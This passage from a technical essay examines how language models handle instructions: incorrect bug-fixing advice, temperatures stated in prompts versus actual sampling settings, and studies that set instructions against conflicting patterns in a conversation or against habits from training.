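| GLM-5 | 86.6 | 56.1 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8 | 58.2 | 15.6 |

One program called a method named "to_back", but the programmer had misspelled the name as "to_backt" in the method's definition. The incorrect instruction placed the bug in the code that handles right turns. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code, left the misspelling unchanged and passed 5 of 99 tests.

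Jaiswal and colleagues then showed each model the faulty program and the incorrect instruction again, and asked whether the instruction had identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered no. The researchers call this "blind obedience" because the models had followed an instruction they recognised as wrong.

The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. The models judged only incorrect instructions, so a model that tended to call every instruction wrong would have scored just as well. The question may also have prompted doubts that were absent while the model was writing code. And in more than half of the cases, every model repaired the program despite the bad advice.

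The table also exaggerates the harm of incorrect instructions because it compares them with correct ones, which tell the model where the bug is. A comparison with no instruction is fairer. According to the paper's summary, the three open models did worse with incorrect instructions than with none, so the bad advice itself hurt them. The summary doesn't make this claim for GPT-5.3 Codex or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

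Both accounts can explain why a model would follow advice it can recognise as wrong. An instruction-tuned model has learned to do what users ask, and the researchers' software kept only the code from each reply, so any objection outside the code would have been discarded. Alternatively, the model may be following a pattern in its training text, where the code after a reviewer's comment usually makes the change the reviewer wanted. The result shows that a model that can judge an instruction when asked may not use that judgement when writing. An expert role could fail for a similar reason, if the model has the relevant knowledge but the prompt doesn't lead it to use that knowledge.

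The study leaves open whether more reasoning would have helped. GPT-5.3 Codex, which lost the least, was the only model that used any reasoning in the main test. Most models did no better or got worse when the researchers increased the reasoning, but that test included no incorrect instructions and capped each reply at 5,000 tokens. Many replies reached the cap before the model had written any code.

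Seeing failing tests didn't make the models more resistant to bad advice either. For programs that the advice had made worse, Jaiswal and colleagues ran up to five more rounds, each with a new incorrect instruction and an example of a failing test. The rate at which models repaired the program instead of obeying stayed flat. However, the researchers deliberately included only cases where a model had already gone wrong, and they counted replies that reached the token cap as continued obedience.

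## Prompts that state a temperature

Some users type "temperature = 0" into a chat when they want a sober answer and "temperature = 1" when they want an imaginative one. The output often changes in roughly the way they hoped. In an ordinary chat, the number is only text in the prompt and doesn't change the decoder's setting, so any change has to come from what the model learned about temperature in training.

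*PRO TIPS*, a beginners' guide from the University of Victoria's library, teaches readers to state a temperature in the prompt. Readers ask ChatGPT-3.5 to continue a sentence about a cat on a mat "with the lowest degree of randomness (temperature=0)", then with a medium degree (0.5) and the highest degree (1). In the guide's examples, the cat groomed itself at 0, swatted at a string at 0.5 and recited Shakespearean sonnets at 1.

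The sonnets suggest that the decoder's setting hadn't changed. An actual temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The guide gives ChatGPT's default as 0.7, and raising it to 1 has a fairly mild effect: a token 100 times less likely than the top one at 0.7 is still 25 times less likely at 1. The prompts also describe the degree of randomness in words, which the guide recommends so that ChatGPT doesn't interpret the number as a measure of heat. The examples therefore can't show the effect of the number alone.

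In *Limiting AI’s imagination*, a post on Joho the Blog, the blogger asked ChatGPT to answer the same question five times in one reply, at temperatures of 0, 5, 20, 50 and 100. He told it that 0 meant the most likely response and 100 a near-random one, and he repeated each prompt three times. When he asked how to stop global warming, ChatGPT recommended renewable energy at 0. At 100, one reply suggested giant space mirrors or teaching cows to burp less.

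That answer is odd, but it is in good English. A decoder actually set to a temperature of 100 would produce gibberish, because a gap of 14 between two logits would give odds of only 1.15 to 1, and almost any token in the vocabulary could come next.

The differences between runs don't fit the stated values either. At a stated temperature of 0, three runs of the global warming question produced three differently worded sentences, although a decoder at 0 should have produced the same one each time. At a stated 100, all three runs of a story about a unicorn and a narwhal ended with the same sentence, in which the unicorn turned into a rainbow. This repetition is weaker evidence if the runs shared a chat, because ChatGPT could then have copied the sentence from an earlier reply.

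### What the words can change

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that a prompt acts at the start of the model's computation, while the decoder picks a token only after the model has produced its final logits. The prompt can therefore change every logit, but the decoder still divides them by the same temperature, T.

The two kinds of change can look very different. In a made-up example, the cat sentence has three possible continuations, "groom", "play" and "recite", with logits of 4, 3 and 0. Raising the actual temperature to 2 halves the logits. Writing "temperature = 2" in the prompt might instead change them to 0, 1 and 4, if the model has learned that high temperatures go with whimsical text. The last column of the table gives the entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are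 equally likely.

| Actual temperature | Prompt | "groom" | "play" | "recite" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No temperature | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 2 | No temperature | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 1 | "Temperature = 2" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

Raising the actual temperature made "recite" more likely, but it still ranked last because temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability. Stating a temperature in the prompt moved it to first place and made the next token more predictable, whereas a high actual temperature makes it less predictable. The output can therefore be strange without being random, as when a cat recites sonnets in every run.

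A model could in principle respond to a stated temperature by flattening its own probabilities. If it halved all its logits whenever a prompt said "temperature = 2", the result would be the same as actually changing the setting. It would need an internal mechanism to do this at every token, and nothing in ordinary training obviously rewards one. GPT-4o failed to produce answers in a requested 70/30 ratio even though it could describe the ratio correctly, which suggests that tuned models are bad at adjusting their output probabilities on request.

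### Models with a fixed temperature

Chatbot users often could not change the actual temperature, and *Unlocking the Potential of Past Research* (2025) notes that chatbots may not offer direct control over it. Programmers could usually set it through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, but this no longer works for many current models.

Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *PerfArena*, while ranking 13 models by the efficiency of the code they write. They wanted to use a temperature of 0 wherever possible in their campaign, which ended in November 2026.

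| Provider | Models tested | Can the user set the temperature to 0? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5, including GPT-6 Astra | No, the API accepts only the default for reasoning models |
| Anthropic | 4, including Claude Opus 5.5 | No, the API accepts only the default for reasoning models |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | No, the API ignores the setting |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | No, the API ignores it in the default thinking mode |
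| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 Flash | Yes |

Eleven of the 13 models therefore ran at their default temperature. When an API ignores the temperature setting, a programmer who sets it to 0 may not notice.

Rewording the prompt is the main way left for users of those 11 models to make an answer more or less adventurous. They can also ask several times and choose among the answers. Neither method makes the output reproducible, and reproducibility is one of the main reasons programmers set the temperature to 0.

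A developer can also let the model change its own temperature setting. Parhar (2025), in *Getting an LLM to Set Its Own Temperature*, describes a small program in which a model can request a new temperature partway through its reply. For example, it might solve a sum at a low temperature, then request a higher one before writing a poem. The request is text, like a number typed by a user, but the software acts on it and changes T. Without such a feature, a temperature stated in a prompt can't affect the setting, but a chatbot could have a hidden one, so a user can't be certain from the outside.

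### What imitation predicts

If a model continues the kind of text its prompt resembles, its response to a stated temperature depends on which kinds of text state a temperature. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, think training data likely contains both explanations of temperature and examples of text that models wrote at high and low temperatures. These are very different types of text.

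People who explain temperature usually call high settings creative and low ones precise, and they write in ordinary, correct prose. Text sampled at a high temperature tends to contain broken wording. Comșa and Shanahan set an older Google model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to a temperature of 1.5 and asked for a sentence about elephants. One result was "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents." Another reply at that setting began "My, as an LLM model trained by Google" and later contained the phrase "shadow parameters".

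A model that imitated explanations of temperature would respond to a high stated temperature with fluent whimsy, while one that imitated real high-temperature samples would make odd word choices and grammatical slips. The sonnets and the space mirrors are fluent whimsy, which suggests that ChatGPT was imitating the explanations. This is also the more likely outcome given how models are trained. The phrase "high temperature" must appear next to "creative" in thousands of tutorials, but few samples on the web are labeled with their temperature, and a model can't learn what the label means from unlabeled samples. Tuning then discourages broken wording.

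However, a model following instructions would also write the fluent, whimsical sentence about the cat, because a user who types "temperature = 1" presumably wants an imaginative answer, not a garbled one. The examples are evidence that the model wasn't imitating high-temperature samples, and that the prompt didn't really change the temperature setting at the more extreme values. They don't show whether the model was obeying the user or continuing a familiar pattern.

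Likewise, putting "Temperature = 0" in the prompt should make an answer plainer and more conventional under either account, but the wording should still vary from run to run, as it did for the global warming question.

### What the actual temperature does

It is only partly right to call temperature a creativity setting, as people often do. Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* They gave Llama 2-Chat, a tuned model with 70 billion parameters, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people then rated 31 of the stories without knowing the temperatures.

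Stories written at higher temperatures were slightly more novel and slightly harder to follow. On a five-point scale, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 would increase novelty by about 0.6 points and difficulty by about 0.5. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences fitted together.

The decoder sampled from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, because the text would otherwise have deteriorated quickly. This limit probably removed much of the broken wording, so clean prose alone doesn't prove that a model ran at a low temperature.

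*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that temperature had a similarly small effect on the variety of ideas. The 990 ideas generated at a temperature of 1 fell into 22 categories, and another 990 generated at 1.5 fell into 23. At 2, the output was often too garbled to categorise. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature at which performance changes sharply is higher for larger models, so models won't all start producing garbled output at 2.

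Style may depend even less on temperature. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts to continue, mostly at temperatures of 0 and 1. They scored the continuations on broad dimensions of style, such as how narrative or informal a text is, and found no systematic effect of temperature in English or Czech. One of the exceptions was a version of GPT-3.5 that came close to the human style at 1 but was among the worst at 0.

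Changing the prompt had a much larger effect in the same study. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually received a short request to continue the text in the same style. When the researchers put ChatGPT's long standard instructions before the task, the model's output was closer in style to GPT-4's than to its own output with the short request. If this holds more widely, users who want a different style lose little by being unable to set the actual temperature, at least between 0 and 1.

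A written request for creativity can make a model's repeated answers more varied, but not very dependably. In *The Price of Format* (2025), higher temperatures reliably increased both the entropy of the output and the differences in meaning between answers. Asking a small Llama model to be creative also helped on some tasks. For simple explanations of everyday questions, it raised the measure of differences in meaning from 0.16 to 0.26. But dropping most of the chat formatting raised it to 0.30, and on most tasks this simpler prompt increased variety more than the request for creativity did.

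### Guessing the temperature from the text

Two studies tested whether models can infer from text what temperature they are running at. Neither tested whether a model follows a temperature stated in the prompt, but their results show what models associate with the word "temperature".

Comșa and Shanahan first asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They got better results by asking it to write a sentence about elephants and then use it to judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote the line about relentless hordes and answered "HIGH".

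They consider this a minimal form of introspection, because the real temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. They offered these replies as illustrations and did not measure how often the model was right.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess. The paper compares the guess to that of a man whose temperature is taken while he sleeps and who is shown the thermometer when he wakes. If he then says he has a fever, he is right, but he hasn't introspected.

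The researchers tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Each prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The model then had to judge whether its temperature was high or low. Each of the nine prompts was run three times at each of the 21 temperatures, for a total of 567 replies per model.

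All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they did no better on their own sentences than on another model's. One would expect this from the first experiment, because a model that answers "HIGH" for every crazy sentence and "LOW" for every factual one will be right half the time if each kind is equally common at both temperatures.

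These results concern guesses about a temperature, but they have an implication for prompts that state one. By Bayes' rule,

p(crazy | HIGH) / p(crazy) = p(HIGH | crazy) / p(HIGH)

Suppose 95% of crazy sentences are marked "HIGH", but only 40% of all sentences are. Crazy sentences would then be about 2.4 times as common among those marked "HIGH" as they are overall. A model that had consistently learned this association would write crazier sentences when a prompt stated a high temperature. The models' answers correlated much more strongly with crazy content than with the actual temperature, so they seem to have learned the association from descriptions of temperature rather than from its real effects.

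That inference is uncertain because language models don't apply Bayes' rule reliably, and an association may be strong in one direction and weak in the other. The word "crazy" also appeared in every prompt, so the models could have based their answers on it without assessing the sentence.

### A decoder that responds to the prompt

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, built a system in which the words of a prompt can change the temperature. Their method, AutoDeco, adds two small networks to an existing language model. At each token, both take the model's internal activations, which depend on the prompt, as input. One predicts a temperature, and the other predicts top-p, a setting that removes the least likely tokens from consideration. The decoder uses both values to choose the next token.

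The researchers trained only the added networks, on solutions to maths problems, and left the language model unchanged. They noticed that adding "I hope the answers can be more innovative and diverse" to a creative prompt raised the predicted temperatures, while asking for answers that were as certain as possible lowered them. This happened only occasionally, and they had not trained the system to do it.

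To make the effect reliable, the team further trained the added networks on prompts containing such requests. The training rewarded predicting a higher temperature after a request for diversity than after no request, and a lower one after a request for the opposite. The table shows the average predicted temperature over 100 test questions and the share of questions on which the temperature moved in the right direction.

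| Request | Mean temperature | Moved as requested | Mean top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | – | 0.79 |
| Low diversity | 0.61 | 99% | 0.73 |
| High diversity | 0.82 | 96% | 0.83 |

The changes were consistent but small. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 4.0 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.72, 5.2 times at 0.61 and 3.4 times at 0.82. Even after the extra training, a request for no randomness lowered the temperature only modestly, leaving it far above 0.

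Wang and colleagues suspect that finer control would require training the language model together with the added networks. The training method may also have limited this control, since it rewarded predictions for being higher or lower than the baseline but set no target for how far they should move.

The occasional effect before the extra training may have a fairly simple explanation. A request for innovative answers changes the activations, and the added networks may have learned to raise the temperature when the activations are typical of text that could continue in many different ways. If so, the system was responding to the kind of text being written rather than to the user's wish for a different setting. The study measured the predicted settings and not the style of the answers, so it also doesn't show how much of any change in the text came from the new temperature and how much from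 the new logits.

AutoDeco shows that a model's activations can carry enough information for a decoder to act on a request about randomness. This requires adding networks that use the activations to set the temperature, T. An ordinary chatbot lacks these networks, so a number in its prompt cannot change T.

### Better than the players it learned from

The difference between a stated and an actual temperature matters most when a model has learned from people who make mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They also proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible.

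A made-up example shows how. Suppose that in every position 60% of the players choose the best move, and the other 40% spread themselves evenly over four bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will play the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T before the total is rescaled to 1, so at 0.5 the best move has a probability of

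0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.90

At a temperature of 0.25, the probability is 0.997. The players make different mistakes, just as the writers each misspell different words, so the model can outplay all of the players.

This doesn't work when many players make the same mistake. If 60% of the players make the same blunder and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of the best move from 0.40 to 0.31, and lowering it to 0 would make the model blunder every time.

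Writing "temperature = 0" in a prompt doesn't have this averaging effect. The words might make careful text more likely, as adding a skill vector made Karvonen's chess model play more like a strong player. In chess, that would change which players the model imitates, but the decoder would still sample from their moves, including their mistakes. If the words moved the model to a group who find the best move 70% of the time, it would play that move 70% of the time at an actual temperature of 1. Lowering the actual temperature could make it play better than anyone in the group. For the words alone to do this, the model would have to sharpen its own probabilities, which is the opposite of the flattening described earlier and no easier.

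A low actual temperature doesn't always make answers more accurate. In the AutoDeco study, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, averaged 51.5% on four sets of competition maths problems when it always took the most likely token (a temperature of 0), compared with 56.6% at a temperature of 1. Another model did slightly better on general tasks when it always took the most likely token (48.4% against 46.4%). Tutorials routinely recommend low temperatures for accuracy, so a model that imitated them might take more care after reading "temperature = 0" on a maths problem where a real temperature of 0 would have lowered its score.

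### Crossing the stated and the actual temperature

As of November 2026, no published experiment appears to have independently varied the temperature stated in the prompt and the actual sampling temperature. The closest is a preliminary test in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026), which combined four prompts with six sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1.3. The prompts differed in how strongly they asked for hypotheses that disagreed with one another, but none stated a temperature, and the test measured only accuracy. No prompt was best for every model, and each combination was tested on about 100 problems, so small differences could be due to chance.

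An experiment on stated temperature could use kettle reviews. The researchers would need an open model, so that they could set the decoder and record the logits. They would ask for short reviews of 50 household products, 20 times each, in four conditions:

| | Actual temperature 0.3 | Actual temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt begins "temperature = 0.3" | 1,000 reviews | 1,000 reviews |
| Prompt begins "temperature = 1.5" | 1,000 reviews | 1,000 reviews |

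The prompt should contain no words such as "random" or "creative", so that any effect comes from the stated temperature. Another set of prompts with an irrelevant setting, such as "batch = 1.5", would show whether any technical-looking number has the same effect. The decoder should be free to choose any token, because a limit like the one in the story experiment would hide broken wording. A short trial would show whether 1.5 is high enough to damage the chosen model's text.

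Four measurements would be useful:

1. Variety across runs, meaning how much the 20 reviews of the same product differ in content.
2. Next-token entropy, calculated from the logits before the decoder divides them by T. Every condition should use the same half-finished reviews for this, since otherwise a mistake early in a review would affect the entropy of everything after it.
3. Wording errors, such as non-existent words and broken grammar, per 1,000 words.
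4. Whimsy, as judged by people who don't know which condition a review came from.

The table shows what should happen when the stated temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.5 and the actual temperature stays fixed. In the last row, the actual temperature rises instead and the prompt stays the same.

| Hypothesis | Variety | Entropy | Wording errors | Whimsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model imitates descriptions of temperature | Small change | Up or down | No change | Clear rise |
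| The model imitates text sampled at high temperatures | Rise | Rise | Rise | Some rise |
| The model flattens its own probabilities | Rise | Rise | Rise | Slight rise |
| The model ignores the number | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| For comparison: a higher actual temperature | Rise | No change | Rise | Slight rise |

The first row has no fixed prediction for entropy because entropy depends on the kind of whimsy. It is low if the model always turns the kettle into a dragon and high if the model invents a different story each time. An obedient model would also match the first row if it treated a high temperature as a request for creativity, so this experiment can't distinguish obedience from imitation of the description.

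The condition with a stated temperature of 1.5 and an actual temperature of 0.3 is the most informative of the four. If the model imitates descriptions, these reviews should be fluent, whimsical and fairly similar from run to run, and the condition with a stated 0.3 and an actual 1.5 should give plain reviews with broken sentences. If the stated temperature has no effect, the reviews in each of these two conditions should resemble those in the other condition with the same actual temperature.

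The second and third hypotheses predict much the same pattern, but additional runs at an actual temperature of 0 would distinguish them. A model that had flattened its probabilities would still rank tokens in the same order, so at 0 it would write the same clean review as before. A model that imitated high-temperature samples could make a broken phrase its most likely continuation, in which case errors would appear even at 0.

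The recorded logits offer a more exact check on flattening. If a stated temperature acts like a real one, it should divide all the differences between logits by the same factor, s:

z_i' − z_j' = (z_i − z_j) / s

Here z and z' are the logits without and with the stated temperature. If the model applies the stated temperature s literally, plotting z' against z at the same point in a review should give a straight line with a slope of 1/s, or about 0.67 for a stated temperature of 1.5. If the model has instead switched to a more whimsical kind of text, the points should scatter, with words like "dragon" far above the line and "boils" below it.

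## Tests that separate following an instruction from continuing a pattern

When a request and the examples in a prompt call for the same style, researchers can't tell from the output which of them produced it. A conflict test makes them call for different outputs. For example, a prompt might ask for a kettle review by an engineer but show carelessly written reviews.

Examples can be ambiguous even without an instruction. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. Each city is both its country's capital and its largest city, so the examples fit either rule. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would leave only the largest-city rule. In a similar test with countries and sports, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave the intended answer 20% of the time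 after eight ambiguous examples and 60% after eight that pointed clearly to one rule.

### Up to fifty contrary replies

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests 13 instruction-tuned models on conversations in which an instruction conflicts with a pattern of earlier replies. The user first tells the model how to answer every question, for example with the word "USA". The conversation then includes 1 to 50 replies that the researchers wrote in advance and attributed to the model, all of which break the instruction, for example by answering "EU". Finally, the user asks another question, and the model writes its own answer.

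Five of the instructions called for a fixed phrase: "USA", "I love being helpful", "I hate being helpful", "The earth is round" or "The earth is flat". Each of the last four was set against its opposite. Eight other instructions called for full answers, for example in Russian instead of French, in JavaScript instead of Python, or in a casual style with emoji instead of a formal academic one. A follow-up added three more. The team tried 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths, with a sampling temperature of 0.

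In the table, compliance is the share of final answers that followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths. The "half" columns give the smallest number of contrary replies at which the model complied at most half the time.

| Model | Fixed phrase: compliance | Half | Full answer: compliance | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
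| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

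With fixed phrases, average compliance ranged from 1% to 99%, and four models complied half the time or less after a single contrary reply. Llama 3.3 still complied 95% of the time after 50 such replies. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this but mention Meta's tuning, chat format and training data as possible causes. With full answers, average compliance ranged from 4% to 70%.

The averages depend on the lengths the researchers chose. Half of the 12 lengths were eight replies or fewer, so a model that always complied at those lengths and never at longer ones would score 50%.

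Compliance was not clearly related to general ability. For fixed phrases, it did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, or IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The small Gemma-3 12B did better on these phrases than GPT-5.2. For full answers, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of significance. With only 13 models, no weaker correlation would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

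### Why some instructions last longer

Models followed an instruction for longer when it agreed with their training. Averaged over all the models, compliance was 32% for "I love being helpful" and 18% for "I hate being helpful". It was 33% for the phrase saying the earth is round and 23% for the one saying it is flat. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, with 87% for the two phrases that agreed with its training and 6% for the other two, so its overall figure of 49% is not representative of either case.

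A model that simply carried out instructions would treat both kinds alike. Tuning could explain the gap if it raised the prior probability of the agreeable phrases, since the prior would then reinforce the instruction in one case and work against it in the other. But a model that had learned to avoid false or hostile statements would also produce the gap, and that is closer to following a different rule than to continuing a pattern. The effect was much weaker in full answers, where models had to express a liking or dislike of being helpful within their replies. The gap there averaged only 4 points and was reversed in five of the 13 models.

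Full answers were more robust than fixed phrases overall (43% against 27%). This could be because the model has to read the question to answer it, or because its replies vary. Camassa and Shiller used their three extra instructions to separate these explanations. One asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while the earlier replies all said "economics". This task requires reading the question but gives one-word answers. The other two asked for a few sentences about animals while the earlier replies were about geography, or the reverse. These replies vary, but the model can write them without reading the question.

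| The model has to write | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One word classifying the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences on a set topic (two versions) | 40–42% | 79–94% | 51–73% |
| Full answers, on average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety in the output is the main source of robustness. The evidence is good for Gemma and GPT-5.2, but Llama 3.3 did much worse with varied sentences than with a fixed word. They call Llama a partial exception because, they say, it was near the ceiling in both the classification task and the set-topic tasks. However, it scored only 51% and 73% in the two set-topic versions.

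The proposed explanation is that induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, compete with a more abstract representation of the task. After a run of identical replies, the induction heads strongly favour "EU". When every reply is different, there is less to copy word for word, so the abstract representation has more influence. The study didn't examine the internals of any model, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, models should follow a request for an engineer's review despite careless examples more reliably than the fixed-phrase results suggest, because no two reviews are the same.

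### Reasoning and misread intentions

Letting a model write out its reasoning greatly increased compliance in both models that Camassa and Shiller tested. With fixed phrases, compliance rose from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B. (The paper gives both 10% and 17% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.) With full answers, it rose from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4 70B.

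The model's reasoning is visible in the remaining failures. In one, the user had asked Hermes to translate every question into Russian, but 43 earlier replies had given French translations. Hermes went back and forth in its reasoning, then decided that the user must have meant French. In another, the model was supposed to say "I hate being helpful", but it concluded from the earlier replies that the assistant's programming ruled out negative statements. In a third, the model's reasoning ended with the correct decision to answer "USA", but it then wrote "EU".

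Only the third clearly looks like continuing a pattern against the model's own judgement. The first is a problem for conflict tests in general, because a user who receives 43 French translations without objecting has given some evidence that French is fine, and a human assistant might reach the same conclusion. A model could therefore continue the pattern because it is trying to do what the user wants. That possibility makes a single failed conflict test ambiguous, even though written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

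Asking a model what it will do can't replace testing it. Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict their behavior just before the final question, and the predictions were right 83.5% of the time, compared with about 73% for always predicting that the model would continue the pattern. Llama 3.3 predicted in only 14% of trials that it would follow the instruction, but it did so in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed what the models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following the instruction fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

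Each added reply in the experiment also has two effects at once, lengthening the pattern and moving the instruction further from the final question. Position alone can matter a lot. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put two conflicting instructions into realistic surrounding text and found that models followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 model settings. A useful control for Camassa and Shiller's test would fill the gap with neutral conversation instead of contrary replies. Another would repeat the instruction just before the final question.

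### One sentence against a definition

An instruction can lose its effect after far fewer than 50 replies. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another. They then gave it an incomplete sentence and recorded the probability of each word. They tested all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words.

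The instruction clearly worked when the incomplete sentence came immediately after it. After being told to read "letter" as "mouse", the model should be more likely to finish "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Averaged over all the pairs, the substitute word's probability rose from 0% to 59%, while the natural word's fell from 18% to 2%.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed one more sentence between the two, without saying that it had anything to do with the instruction.

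| Instruction | Next sentence | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Almost none |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reverses it |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Weakens it |

The same sentences had very little effect without an instruction. A model that treated the instruction's definition as a fixed rule would have ignored these sentences, while one that only continued the latest usage should have responded to them with or without the instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model treats the instruction as evidence that later text can revise.

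Simple repetition might explain the two reversals, because the word in the added sentence became more likely both times. It doesn't explain the last row, where "mouse" became less likely after appearing in the sentence. The instruction was also about how to interpret a word, but the test measured which word the model wrote. A model could follow the instruction perfectly by interpreting "letter" as "mouse" whenever it appears, and still use "mouse" for the animal. The study also covers only one model, from a generation that is now outdated.

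### Instructions that oppose a habit

The competing pattern can also come from training, even when the prompt contains no examples. Farajidizaji and Raina tried their unusual instructions (to give a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or double the answer) on five sizes of Qwen3.5. They measured how often a model still gave the usual answer, counting only questions it got right under a normal instruction, so that ordinary errors wouldn't count as following the unusual one. The table gives these failure rates in per cent for one data set for each type of instruction.

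| Parameters | Reading questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96 | 94 | 61 |
| 2 billion | 98 | 84 | 22 |
| 4 billion | 81 | 37 | 20 |
| 9 billion | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 27 billion | 4 | 9 | 18 |

The smallest models nearly always fell back on the usual answer in the first two tasks, and the largest rarely did. In arithmetic, the 27-billion-parameter model fell back on it more often than the 9-billion-parameter model, which nobody has explained. The first two arithmetic figures mean little, because those models solved only about 16 and 11 of the 180 problems in the first place.

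Some of the middle values may reflect guessing. A model choosing at random would be right 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with only "positive" and "negative". The 9-billion-parameter model had exactly these failure rates in reading and film reviews. It may have guessed because the instruction confused it, rather than following the instruction in some cases and ignoring it in others.

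Being larger evidently helps a model override a habit from training, at least within this family. Size didn't reliably help against patterns in a conversation, where Qwen3 235B complied less often than Qwen3 30B with both fixed phrases and full answers. Those two models differ in more than size, but the contrast is a reason not to treat "instruction-following" as a single ability that one test can measure.

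### An invented style

A tester can also ask for a style that no training text has, such as a kettle review in which every sentence has exactly seven words and names a part of the kettle, and all the faults come before the merits. If the model writes one from the description alone, it isn't continuing a familiar type of text.

A model that succeeds with an invented style can't have selected the whole text type from its training, but it may still have selected and combined smaller patterns. Tong and colleagues make a similar point about long tasks. A model that could only select among tasks from its training could never select a new one, but it could carry out the new task as a series of familiar steps. Failure is ambiguous too, since a model may fail a style's word-count rule only because it is bad at counting words, as many models are. The tester should check each rule separately before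 combining them.

She can also never be sure that a style is new to the model. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiment, which tested unfamiliar instructions. Their example of the problem is a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply", while the model knows the word mainly from programming, where it means "undo". In their theory, the error after N examples is roughly at most

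β exp(−αN + L·d)

Here α is the evidence that each example provides about the task, d is the distance between the odd instruction and a familiar one, L measures how sensitive the model is to that distance, and β covers effects that don't depend on N. More examples eventually outweigh d if they all use "revert" in the same way, because d stays fixed. They may not help if each example has its own odd wording, because the effect of the distance then grows along with the evidence.

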